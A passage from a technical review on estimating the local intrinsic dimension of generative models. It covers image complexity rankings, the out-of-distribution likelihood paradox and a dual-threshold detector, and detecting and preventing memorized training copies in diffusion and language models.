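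Users can check the Hessian method more directly. The method works if the eigenvalues form two separate groups with the cutoff *κ* between them, so the user can pick a noise level at which almost no eigenvalues lie near *κ*. Such a gap confirms that the network separates two kinds of directions, but not that it has put each direction in the right group. According to the paper, ordinary checks of a model's training may not guarantee correct grouping for complex real data.

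### Disagreement on images

Nobody knows the true local dimension of a photograph, so researchers can only compare the methods with each other and with rough measures of complexity. With a fully connected network, FLIPD's estimates averaged about 130 for MNIST digits and 170 for clothing images. Kamkari and colleagues note that earlier neighbour-based studies gave lower values, and argue that neighbour methods underestimate the dimension of images.

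The results depended heavily on the network. With UNets, which generate much better images, the FLIPD curves had no knee or had one at a negative dimension. The exact formula can't give a negative value, so the learned scores must contain errors that distort the dimension estimate but barely affect image quality. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that UNets handle fine detail well at the expense of broader patterns, but they didn't test this.

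Kamkari and colleagues argue that the ranking of images is still meaningful. They compared it with the images' PNG file sizes, which are a crude measure of complexity because PNG compresses simple images into smaller files. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. FLIPD and the normal-bundle method used the same UNets.

| Method | MNIST | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
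|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIPD | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Normal bundle | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Local PCA | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.01 |

These numbers also limit how closely the methods' rankings can match. If one ranking has a correlation of 0.88 with file size and another has 0.48, the correlation between the two rankings can be anywhere from about 0 to about 0.84. On the clothing images, two methods that use the same network may therefore order the images quite differently. FLIPD and local PCA can't have a correlation above about 0.48 there.

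A high correlation with file size is also limited evidence that an estimator is good. Kamkari and colleagues note that even a perfect estimator need not reach a correlation of 1. If an estimate matched file size perfectly, one could use the size of the image's PNG file instead of a diffusion model. The correlation falls as the noise level rises, which they interpret as a shift from texture to the content of the picture.

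They also used FLIPD with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, to rank 1,600 images by estimated dimension. Stable Diffusion compresses an image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384 before adding noise, so FLIPD measures the dimension of the compressed version. This matches the dimension of the original image only if the compression preserves it, which they left for later work to test. The images with the lowest estimates were visibly simpler than those with the highest, and blank images and placeholder icons were generally among the lowest. FLIPD took 0.2 seconds per image, while the normal-bundle method would have needed two and a half hours just to compute the score vectors.

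*Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* reports a similar ordering, from plain backgrounds to cluttered scenes, with the same generator. Such orderings show that the estimates respond to complexity, but not that an estimate of 130 means an image can vary in 130 independent ways. Two images with equally complex content can also still differ in how well the model has learned the data distribution around them.

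## Likelihood and dimension together: the out-of-distribution paradox

A generative model can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than new images of the kind it was trained on, the opposite of what we would expect. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* when they trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46, while photographs of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the density at a typical house number was about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as at a typical CIFAR-10 image.

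The same happened with two other kinds of generative model and with a flow trained on clothing, which gave 2.96 for new clothing and 1.83 for handwritten digits. Stopping training early did not prevent it. But the effect occurs in only one direction. A flow trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers, as one would expect.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that the CIFAR-10 model never generates images of house numbers. This is paradoxical because the model assigns those images a higher likelihood than its own training data.

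### High density, negligible probability

Kamkari and colleagues explain the paradox in five steps:

1. Likelihood is a density, not a probability. The probability of generating an image close to *x* is roughly the density at *x* times the volume over which the density stays that high.
2. The model never generates house numbers, so the probability near them must be negligible.
3. The density there is high, so the volume must be tiny.
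4. A density can be high over a tiny volume if it concentrates around a manifold of few dimensions, because it is then narrow in all the other directions.
5. A high likelihood together with a low LID, measured on the manifold that the model has learned, is therefore a sign that the image is out-of-distribution (OOD).

They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. Suppose 99.9% of the probability belongs to a thin sheet, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.0001. The other 0.1% belongs to a distant thread, with standard deviations of 1, 0.0001 and 0.0001. The density at the centre of each is proportional to its weight divided by the product of its standard deviations, which is 9,990 for the sheet and 100,000 for the thread. The thread is about ten times as dense at its centre, but only one sample in a thousand comes from it.

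The difference arises because the sheet is wide in one more direction than the thread. A wide direction is 10,000 times as wide as a narrow one, so the thread has a ten-thousandth of the sheet's volume. With ten times the density, it has a thousandth of the sheet's probability. Images have far more directions in which widths can differ. If the thread were a tenth as wide as the sheet in 100 directions, it could have a weight of 10⁻⁵⁰, too small for anyone ever to see a sample from it, and still be 10⁵⁰ times as dense.

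Training does little to remove such a thread, because it rewards high density at the training images, and giving 0.1% of the probability to a thread elsewhere lowers the log density at each training image by only 0.001. So a model can fit its training data very well and still have the problem.

The argument also explains why the paradox occurs in only one direction. If the unfamiliar images had more dimensions than the training data, a high density around them would cover a large volume. The model would then generate them, which it doesn't.

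Strictly speaking, the LID is 3 at the centre of both Gaussians, because each has some width in every direction. The values of 2 and 1 describe them only at scales between 0.0001 and 1. A flow's density also fills the whole space, so a useful estimate has to ignore directions in which the density is narrower than some cutoff.

### The dual-threshold rule

Kamkari and colleagues use this argument to build a detector that accepts an image only if its likelihood and its LID are both above a threshold. They estimate LID for flows by counting the directions in which the flow stretches noise by more than a cutoff, and for diffusion models with a variant of the normal-bundle method.

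The table gives AUCs in percent for six pairs of datasets. "Compression" adds the size of the compressed image file to the flow's log likelihood. "Reconstruction" adds noise to an image, removes it with the diffusion model, and uses a separate pretrained network to help measure how much the image has changed.

| Trained on / tested against | Flow, likelihood | Flow, compression | Flow, dual | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, reconstruction | Diffusion, dual |
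|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing / digits | 7.3 | 93.9 | 95.1 | 24.0 | 97.0 | 91.2 |
| Clothing / handwritten characters | 8.5 | 93.5 | 86.4 | 95.2 | 99.2 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 6.3 | 83.5 | 93.6 | 6.4 | 87.6 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10 / celebrity faces | 39.1 | 47.9 | 65.5 | 36.0 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Digits / clothing | 100.0 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| House numbers / CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 77.1 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 99.6 |

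The dual rule corrects the worst failures of likelihood without hurting detection on the pairs where likelihood already works. The compression method loses more than 20 points on one such pair, when a flow trained on house numbers is tested on CIFAR-10. But the dual rule helps much less when the out-of-distribution images are not much simpler than the training data. On celebrity faces it reaches about 65%, while an energy-based model built specifically for OOD detection reaches 88.7%. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the rule gets 56%, close to chance, with either type of model.

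These AUCs are also optimistic. A rule with two thresholds has no single ROC curve, so Kamkari and colleagues use the best pair of thresholds at each false-positive rate. Finding that pair requires examples of the OOD images. Some pairs switch the LID test off, so the rule can't score below likelihood alone, apart from small errors in the calculation.

In an ablation with the flow, LID alone had an AUC of 95.1% for clothing against digits and 93.6% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the same as the dual rule. With the datasets swapped, LID alone scored 0.6% and 1.4%, and the dual rule had the same AUC as likelihood alone. The diffusion model gave the same pattern. On these pairs, the dual rule therefore only matched whichever of its two measures turned out to be better.

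In practice, a user has to fix both thresholds in advance. Setting each to reject 2.5% of clean images, for example, would limit false alarms to 5%. The detection rate at thresholds like these would be more useful than the AUC, but the paper doesn't report one.

The rule also rejects simple images that belong to the training distribution, such as the dark clothes to which Tempczyk and colleagues' method gave a dimension near 0. The mass argument doesn't justify rejecting them, because a low-dimensional region can hold plenty of probability if its density is high enough. In the Gaussian example, multiplying the density by 10,000 for each extra wide direction gives the right probabilities, which suggests using a weighted sum of log likelihood and LID. Separate thresholds on likelihood and LID are a cruder test of probability mass.

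### Images the model made itself

To rule out a poor fit to the training data as the cause of the paradox, Kamkari and colleagues replaced the real in-distribution images with images the model had generated, which by definition come from the model's own distribution.

The paradox was more severe for generated images than for real ones. Using likelihood to separate generated CIFAR-10-like images from house numbers gave an AUC of 1.4% for the flow and 0.0% for the diffusion model. The dual rule raised these to 95.0% and 98.7%. Generated images had lower likelihoods than OOD images even for models trained on digits, where likelihood works well on real images.

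Some of the diffusion results need checking, however. For a model trained on digits and tested against clothing, likelihood has an AUC of 0.0% on generated images in one table and 84.3% in another. The second table uses samples of only 512 images, but the small sample can't explain so large a gap.

### How far to trust the LID estimates

Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that their diffusion-based estimator gives very different values for images than established estimators do. They suspect the rule works anyway because it depends only on how the estimator ranks the images, but an estimator with the wrong scale can also rank them incorrectly.

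The ranking depends on the cutoff, which Kamkari and colleagues choose so that the average estimate on training images matches local principal component analysis. With a fixed cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰, the flow's AUC for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers fell from 93.6% to 73.0%. They later tested the normal-bundle method with its original counting rule on synthetic mixtures of known dimension, and it scored only 0.34 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect. The OOD experiments used a different cutoff, so this result doesn't invalidate them, but we can't assume the method ranks inputs correctly.

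### Typical sets

Nalisnick and colleagues' 2019 paper explains the paradox using the typical set, the region where samples almost always fall, rather than low-dimensional manifolds. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations away because there is far more volume at that distance. An image can therefore have a very high likelihood and still be atypical, so the paper's test flags images whose log likelihood is unusually far from the training average in either direction.

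Both accounts use the fact that probability depends on volume as well as density, but they can give different results for the same point. The normal distribution has the same LID at its centre as everywhere else, so only the typicality test would flag the centre. If the thread in the earlier example were exactly as dense as the sheet, LID would detect it but the typicality test would not. Kamkari and colleagues' results on generated images are consistent with both accounts, since under either one samples can have a lower density than points that the model never generates.

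Running both tests on the same model would compare them directly, but Kamkari and colleagues didn't include typicality in their comparison. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) ran the typicality test on a different flow and left out the dual rule. Typicality scored 88.7% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, where likelihood alone scored 2.6%, so most of the improvement on this pair doesn't require LID. For CIFAR-10 against celebrity faces, typicality scored 36.3%, well below the dual rule's 65.5%. The difference favours the dimension account, but likelihood alone already scored 63.5% on Kim and Yoon's flow, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

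### Image complexity

Another explanation is that simple images get high likelihoods because they are simple. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem made this precise with an identity that Kim and Yoon use. Let *P* be the training distribution, *Q* the other distribution and *M* the model. Then

average log likelihood on *P* − average log likelihood on *Q* = KL(*Q*, *M*) − KL(*P*, *M*) + entropy of *Q* − entropy of *P*

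The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the model fits a distribution and is 0 for a perfect fit. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If the model fits *P* well, the paradox appears whenever the entropy of *Q* is lower than that of *P* by more than KL(*Q*, *M*).

Kim and Yoon tested this by adding noise to the house-number images, which raises their entropy. Once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, likelihood alone was enough to detect the images almost perfectly. But adding noise to every pixel also raises the images' dimension, which at small scales reaches the number of pixels, so the experiment supports the explanation based on dimension equally well.

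Complexity and dimension are hard to separate in real images too, since Kamkari and colleagues' later estimates ranked images much as compressed file size does. The most informative experiment would keep the dual rule and replace LID with file size. Their ablation instead replaced LID with the steepness of the log density, which reached only 51.6% for clothing against digits and 72.2% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. LID is clearly better than that, but it may still be working as a measure of complexity. The compression method's poor results don't rule this out, because it combines file size and likelihood into one score and so has no separate likelihood threshold.

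### What flows learn from pixels

The mass argument explains how a good model can have a thin region of high density that contains house numbers, but not why the region contains house numbers in particular. For flows, Kamkari and colleagues adopt an explanation from Kirichenko and colleagues and from Schirrmeister and colleagues, who found that flows for images respond mainly to correlations between nearby pixels. House numbers have these correlations too, so the model gives them a high density even though it was not trained on any. Kamkari and colleagues guess that diffusion models behave similarly.

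If pixels are the problem, likelihood should work better on other data, and two recent papers report that it does. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model to compute likelihoods on the activations of pretrained networks instead of on pixels, and matched state-of-the-art detectors. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) applied a simple flow to 47 tabular datasets. Likelihood had the highest average AUC of 14 methods, 85.8%, and its AUC fell below 50% on only one dataset.

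Kim and colleagues attribute this to tables having fewer columns than images have pixels, and to the columns being less correlated than the pixels. When they reduced images from 1,024 components to 30, the AUC for CIFAR-100 against house numbers rose from 8.4% to 34.9%. It was still worse than chance, so the number of coordinates can't be the whole cause.

### Is a better density a better detector?

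These explanations all treat the high likelihoods as a fault to correct, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that even an accurate density is not a principled score for detecting OOD inputs. In its example, the training data follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and the OOD data follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact training density gives an AUC of 85.5%, because it also gives low scores to training points far to the left, where OOD points are rare. A wrong model centred far to the left does better, with an AUC of 92.1%.

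*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found a similar result in practice, with partly trained flows detecting out-of-distribution data at least as well as fully trained ones, and mostly better. Neither result involves a low-dimensional manifold, so dimension can't explain every failure of likelihood. *Resultant* (2024) describes the fundamental causes as unresolved.

Kim and Yoon's own detector, SPEM, uses a network pretrained on ImageNet to measure how similar an image is to the training images. It adds more noise to less similar images and then computes the flow's likelihood. For CIFAR-10, it scored 99.2% against house numbers and 98.3% against celebrity faces. Similarity alone scored slightly higher, at 99.5% and 98.9%. SPEM also worked about as well when Kim and Yoon discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise, so nearly all of its detection ability on these pairs came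 from the pretrained network.

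## Memorized examples: too few dimensions

In the out-of-distribution experiments, low LID helped to identify images that a model never generates. Ross and colleagues use it to identify copies of training examples, which a model generates too often. The two uses are compatible because a model that repeatedly generates a training photograph must assign it noticeable probability, unlike an image it never generates.

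### The manifold memorization hypothesis

Ross and colleagues compare two dimensions at a training example. The true dimension is the dimension of the data manifold, which is the number of independent ways real examples vary around this one. The learned dimension is the dimension of the model's manifold. Their manifold memorization hypothesis is that a model memorizes an example if the model's manifold passes through the example but has too few dimensions there.

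If the learned dimension is lower than the true one, the model has overfitted. If both are low, the model has learned the data correctly and the data cause the copying. The table uses invented numbers for a hypothetical case in which portraits vary in 30 independent ways.

| What the model generates near a training example | True dimension | Learned dimension | Cause of memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
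| New portraits | 30 | 30 | None |
| One training portrait, always identical | 30 | 0 | Overfitting |
| That portrait with different background colours | 30 | 3 | Overfitting |
| A logo that appears many times in the training data | 0 | 0 | Data |
| An advertisement that the training data contain in every colour | 3 | 3 | Data |

An exact copy has dimension 0 because nothing about it can vary. If one colour can vary, that adds three dimensions, one each for red, green and blue.

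Partial copies are hard to find by comparing pixels. If half the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image change by 0.5 in each colour, the new image is about 20 away from the original, roughly the distance between two unrelated images. The learned dimension is low wherever the layout is fixed, however much the colours vary.

More training data or a better model can reduce overfitting, but a better model would reproduce the logo just as faithfully. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the duplicates or otherwise change the data. Comparing the model's likelihood on training and test data, a common check for overfitting, doesn't reveal this kind of memorization.

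The hypothesis doesn't specify how large the gap between the two dimensions must be. In a ball of radius *r* around the portrait with a variable background, the data's probability is roughly proportional to *r*³⁰ and the model's to *r*³. Each time *r* halves, the ratio of the model's probability to the data's grows by a factor of 2²⁷, or about 134 million. Ross and colleagues prove that any gap makes this ratio grow without limit as *r* shrinks, which satisfies an earlier formal definition of copying. But a model that has learned 29 of the 30 ways portraits vary would also satisfy that definition at every portrait, although few people would call its output copies.

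The hypothesis also assumes that the learned manifold roughly follows the data. If the model fits badly, its dimension says nothing about memorization.

### Duplicates and prompts

Ross and colleagues prove that independently drawn data can contain exact duplicates only at points where the true dimension is 0. Conversely, if such a point exists, a large enough sample will almost certainly contain duplicates of it. Near-duplicates, such as photos of one product in several colours, have a true dimension that is low but above 0.

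The theoretical limit is therefore the same for an image with two copies as for one with 10,000, although the second is a much greater risk. But ID(*r*), the value at a positive radius, depends on the number of copies. If exact copies make up half of the data within *r*, ID(*r*) is half the dimension of the surrounding data, and if they make up 99%, it is a hundredth. So an estimate at a finite scale may be more useful here than the limit.

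A prompt can also lower the dimension, because it restricts the images a model may generate, and a restricted set can't have more dimensions than the full one. A request for Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* leaves little to vary, so even a perfect model would reproduce the print. If only a few training images match a prompt, the model may also overfit to them, in which case both the prompt and the overfitting lower the dimension.

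### Tests from a circle to Stable Diffusion

Ross and colleagues first trained a diffusion model on 100 points drawn from a circle and from a single point at its centre. By chance, one training point lay alone in its part of the circle. The model produced near-exact copies of that point with an estimated dimension near 0, although the circle has dimension 1. It also reproduced the centre, where the true dimension is 0, so both kinds of memorization occurred in one model.

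For CIFAR-10, they generated 50,000 images with each of two existing models, the diffusion model iDDPM and the generative adversarial network StyleGAN2-ADA. They ranked the images by similarity to their closest training image using two measures, pixel distance adjusted for how crowded the surrounding data are, and SSCD, which compares features from a network trained to detect copied images. They inspected the top 250 or 300 images under each measure and labelled them as exact copies, partial copies or not memorized.

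In both models, copies generally had a lower learned dimension than other images. The training images behind exact copies also had low estimates of the true dimension, which suggests that the data caused the memorization. For StyleGAN2-ADA, partial copies had low learned dimensions, but the matching training images had ordinary true dimensions, which suggests overfitting. The values for memorized and other images overlapped, and the paper shows their distributions without giving an AUC.

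Two choices favour these results. For iDDPM, Ross and colleagues picked the noise level by checking how well the estimates tracked memorization in 1,000 generated images. They also estimated the true dimension with a version of local principal component analysis that drops distant neighbours when much closer ones exist. This estimate can't exceed the number of neighbours used, so an image with only a few near-duplicates automatically gets a low value. For exact copies, a low "true dimension" may reflect little more than the presence of near-duplicates in the training set.

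The largest test used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 86 training images that earlier work had identified as memorized. The comparison set had 4,251 images: 2,000 from a collection of attractive web images, 2,000 everyday photographs, and 251 drawings of creatures from the game Tuxemon. FLIPD, the fast estimate from the score function, was lower for the memorized images whether or not the model was given their captions. No estimator of the true dimension could handle images of this size, so the test couldn't distinguish memorization caused by overfitting from memorization caused by the data.

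The strongest signal came from a different quantity, the guidance vector. This is the difference between the scores Stable Diffusion computes with and without the prompt, which the model amplifies when generating an image. Wen and colleagues had already found that this vector is unusually long for prompts that lead to memorized images. Ross and colleagues attribute this to the large scores needed to pull samples onto a low-dimensional manifold.

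A calculation for flat surfaces makes the link with dimension more exact. Suppose the scores are perfect and the images that match the prompt lie on a flat part of the model's full manifold. At a noised image, the two scores are equal in every direction that leaves the full manifold, so those components cancel. The guidance vector's typical length is then √*n*/*δ*, where *n* is the number of dimensions the prompt removes and *δ* is the size of the noise. This signal may be clearer than FLIPD because the cancellation removes thousands of directions in which the network could make errors. But unlike FLIPD, the guidance vector can't be used to check a training image without a caption.

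### Simple images also have few dimensions

A plain image has a low LID even if the model hasn't memorized it, because little in it can vary. The images from StyleGAN2-ADA with the lowest learned dimensions were the simplest, not necessarily the copies. Models also memorize simple images more often, so a detector that only measured simplicity could still appear to detect memorization.

Ross and colleagues tried to correct for image complexity by dividing each estimate by the size of the image's PNG file. The lowest values then included memorized images that weren't simple, such as cars, but the separation improved only slightly. In the Stable Diffusion test, the Tuxemon drawings had smaller files than the memorized images but higher FLIPD estimates, so simplicity can't explain that result. However, FLIPD also rises when an image lies off the learned manifold, so the drawings' estimates may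 be high partly because the model fits them poorly.

*Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* controls for file size more directly. It tested images from a set of 200,000 generated by a published CIFAR-10 diffusion model. A search for the closest matches in the training set, followed by visual inspection, found 126 copies of training images. The comparison images came from the same model and had PNG file sizes within 249 bytes of the copies' average. The Hessian method separated the two groups with an AUC of 99.87%.

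File size can therefore explain very little of this result, but the choice of images probably made the task easier. The 126 copies had to rank among the closest matches and pass a human inspection, which favours obvious cases. The paper doesn't report whether the comparison set included images that ranked high but failed the inspection. Several of the 126 may also be copies of one training image, which would leave fewer independent cases.

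The memorization test covers only one model that generates 32-by-32-pixel images, although the abstract mentions "large-scale diffusion models". The test includes no other detector for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the filtering helped. It also doesn't establish whether the copies came from overfitting. In Ross and colleagues' tests on the same dataset, exact copies mostly seemed to come from the data rather than from overfitting.

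Copies were also rare, at about one in 1,600 generated images. If a detector flagged 1% of the other images, it would produce about 2,000 false positives in this collection and at most 126 true positives. The published AUC doesn't show whether the method could keep its false-positive rate well below 1%.

### Local dimension against a new spectral measure

In *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors on the same generated images. They trained a diffusion model and a rectified-flow model on 4,096 small celebrity portraits, few enough for the models to memorize many of them. A rectified-flow model learns to move noise towards data along nearly straight paths. They counted a generated image as memorized if it was much closer to its nearest training image than to its second nearest.

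They analyze the whole path from noise to image. At each step, they compute the Jacobian of the network's noise prediction, which describes how the prediction responds to small changes in the noisy image. At intermediate noise, the response in one direction becomes much stronger than in all the others, and at low noise the responses in the other directions become similarly strong. Both changes are more pronounced on paths that end in a copy. After the first change, random disturbances also affect the final image less on these paths.

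Jaziri and colleagues call a region a memorization basin if no disturbance up to a chosen size at each remaining step can prevent a copy. Testing this directly would mean trying out a huge number of disturbances, so they looked for a cheaper signal at the end of the path. Their measure, Jacobian effective rank (JER), is

JER = (trace of the Jacobian)² / (sum of its squared entries)

In theory, JER is another measure of local dimension. On a flat *d*-dimensional surface in *D* dimensions, the Jacobian is 0 along the surface and 1/*δ* in each of the *D* − *d* perpendicular directions. Its trace is (*D* − *d*)/*δ* and its sum of squares is (*D* − *d*)/*δ*², so JER equals *D* − *d*. An isolated training image has *d* = 0, so its JER is the highest possible, 1,024 for these portraits.

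JER's advantage is that an error common to all perpendicular directions, which can shift FLIPD's estimate by many dimensions, cancels out.

The table gives percentages for 1,000 generated images per model, none of which were used to set the thresholds. "Score length" is the length of the score without a prompt. "Recovery" measures how far the other directions catch up along the path.

| Method | AUC, diffusion | Detected | False alarms | AUC, rectified flow | Detected | False alarms | Time per image |
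|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIPD | 84.5 | 43.7 | 6.8 | 72.0 | 31.0 | 10.6 | 0.04 s |
| Normal bundle | 90.2 | 45.2 | 4.8 | 76.0 | 33.8 | 10.3 | 0.92 s |
| Score length | 86.0 | 54.2 | 6.6 | 78.3 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.01 s |
| Recovery | 82.3 | 30.5 | 4.4 | 91.2 | 78.9 | 12.1 | about 40 s |
| JER | 95.6 | 89.8 | 11.4 | 87.0 | 40.3 | 6.5 | 0.06–0.07 s |

JER did best on the diffusion model but also raised the most false alarms there. On the rectified-flow model it missed about 60% of the copies, and recovery did much better but took more than 600 times as long. FLIPD, the normal-bundle method and JER should all reflect the same dimension, so their results differ because of how they extract it from an imperfect network. Score length, which isn't a dimension estimate, beat FLIPD on both models with about a quarter of the computation.

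All these AUCs are below the Hessian method's 99.87%, but the tests aren't comparable. Jaziri and colleagues didn't test the Hessian method. They labelled every image by a fixed rule, so their test presumably includes borderline cases that a person picking out obvious copies would leave out.

The true dimension of a real image is unknown, so theory provides no cutoff below which a learned dimension is too low. Jaziri and colleagues set each threshold on 1,000 other generated images with known labels, requiring a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. On new images from the same diffusion model, JER's false-alarm rate was 11.4%. A different model would need a new threshold, since the scale of the estimates depends on the network. Setting that threshold requires known copies, which someone first has to find by searching the training data.

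### Preventing copies

A signal of memorization can also help prevent it. Ross and colleagues used FLIPD to find which words in a prompt lowered the dimension most, then had GPT-4 replace some of them with similar words. For example, "Talks on the Precepts and Buddhist Ethics" became "discussions about the precepts and Buddhist principles", and the new prompt no longer produced a copy.

They replaced between one and eight words or word fragments per prompt. Replacing more made the images less similar to the training images but also a worse match for the prompt. Choosing the words by their contribution gave a better compromise than choosing them at random. However, FLIPD did no better than the guidance vector, which Wen and colleagues had already used to find such words.

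Ross and colleagues also tried adjusting the prompt's numerical representation directly to raise the estimated dimension. This reduced copying up to a point, but going further filled the images with chaotic textures. Such textures give an image many more ways to vary without adding content, so a higher dimension is not a good goal in itself.

Jaziri and colleagues instead intervene during generation. At selected steps, they reverse the part of the model's update that points along the dominant direction of the Jacobian. In the models that memorized most, this reduced the share of outputs that were copies from 51.6% to 7.6% with diffusion and from 60.2% to 8.0% with rectified flow. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, it made images less similar to known memorized ones, but they matched the prompt somewhat less well.

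They also tried penalizing the dominant direction during training, which reduced the share of copies from 8.8% to 1.6%. Each training step took 3.8 times as long, and a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images rose from 54.9 to 59.8. Jaziri and colleagues point out that removing exact copies can itself raise this measure, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the images look worse.

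### Dimension and memorization in language models

*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (Arnold, 2025) studied whether language models are more likely to memorize texts of low dimension. The experiments used four GPT-Neo models, ranging from about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters, and 1,000 equally long sequences from their training data. Each model received the beginning of a sequence and continued it by always choosing the most probable next token. The sequence counted as memorized if the continuation matched the original exactly.

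Arnold measured a text's dimension by first using BERT, a separate language model, to turn each token into a point. The TwoNN method then estimated one dimension for the whole cloud from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. A passage from a website's privacy policy had a dimension of 2.08, while a description of a lakeside town had 9.07.

The relationship with memorization depended on how often a text appeared in the training data:

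- With fewer than 10 copies, all four models memorized low-dimensional texts more often than high-dimensional ones.
- With 10 to 100 copies, the same trend mostly held for the large models but was weaker. For the small models it reversed slightly.
- With 100 to 1,000 copies, dimension made almost no difference.

Arnold shows the size of these effects only in plots, which average the memorization rate within each of 25 ranges of dimension. If the 1,000 sequences are split evenly among the three groups, each average covers only about 13 sequences, so small trends such as the reversal may be noise.

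The low-dimensional texts may also have had more near-duplicates in the training data. Arnold counted only exact duplicates, but privacy policies often share sentences with small changes. A model could have seen nearly the same passage hundreds of times even if the exact text appeared only once, and this repetition could produce the trend without any direct effect of dimension.

This dimension describes how the tokens within one text are spread out, whereas the one in the manifold memorization hypothesis describes how many ways there are to vary the text and still get a plausible one. Because it comes from BERT, it is the same for all four GPT-Neo models, even though the larger ones memorize more. It might help predict which texts are at risk of being memorized, but it can't show whether a particular model has memorized one. The closest counterpart for images is visual complexity, which Ross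 and colleagues had to treat as a confound.
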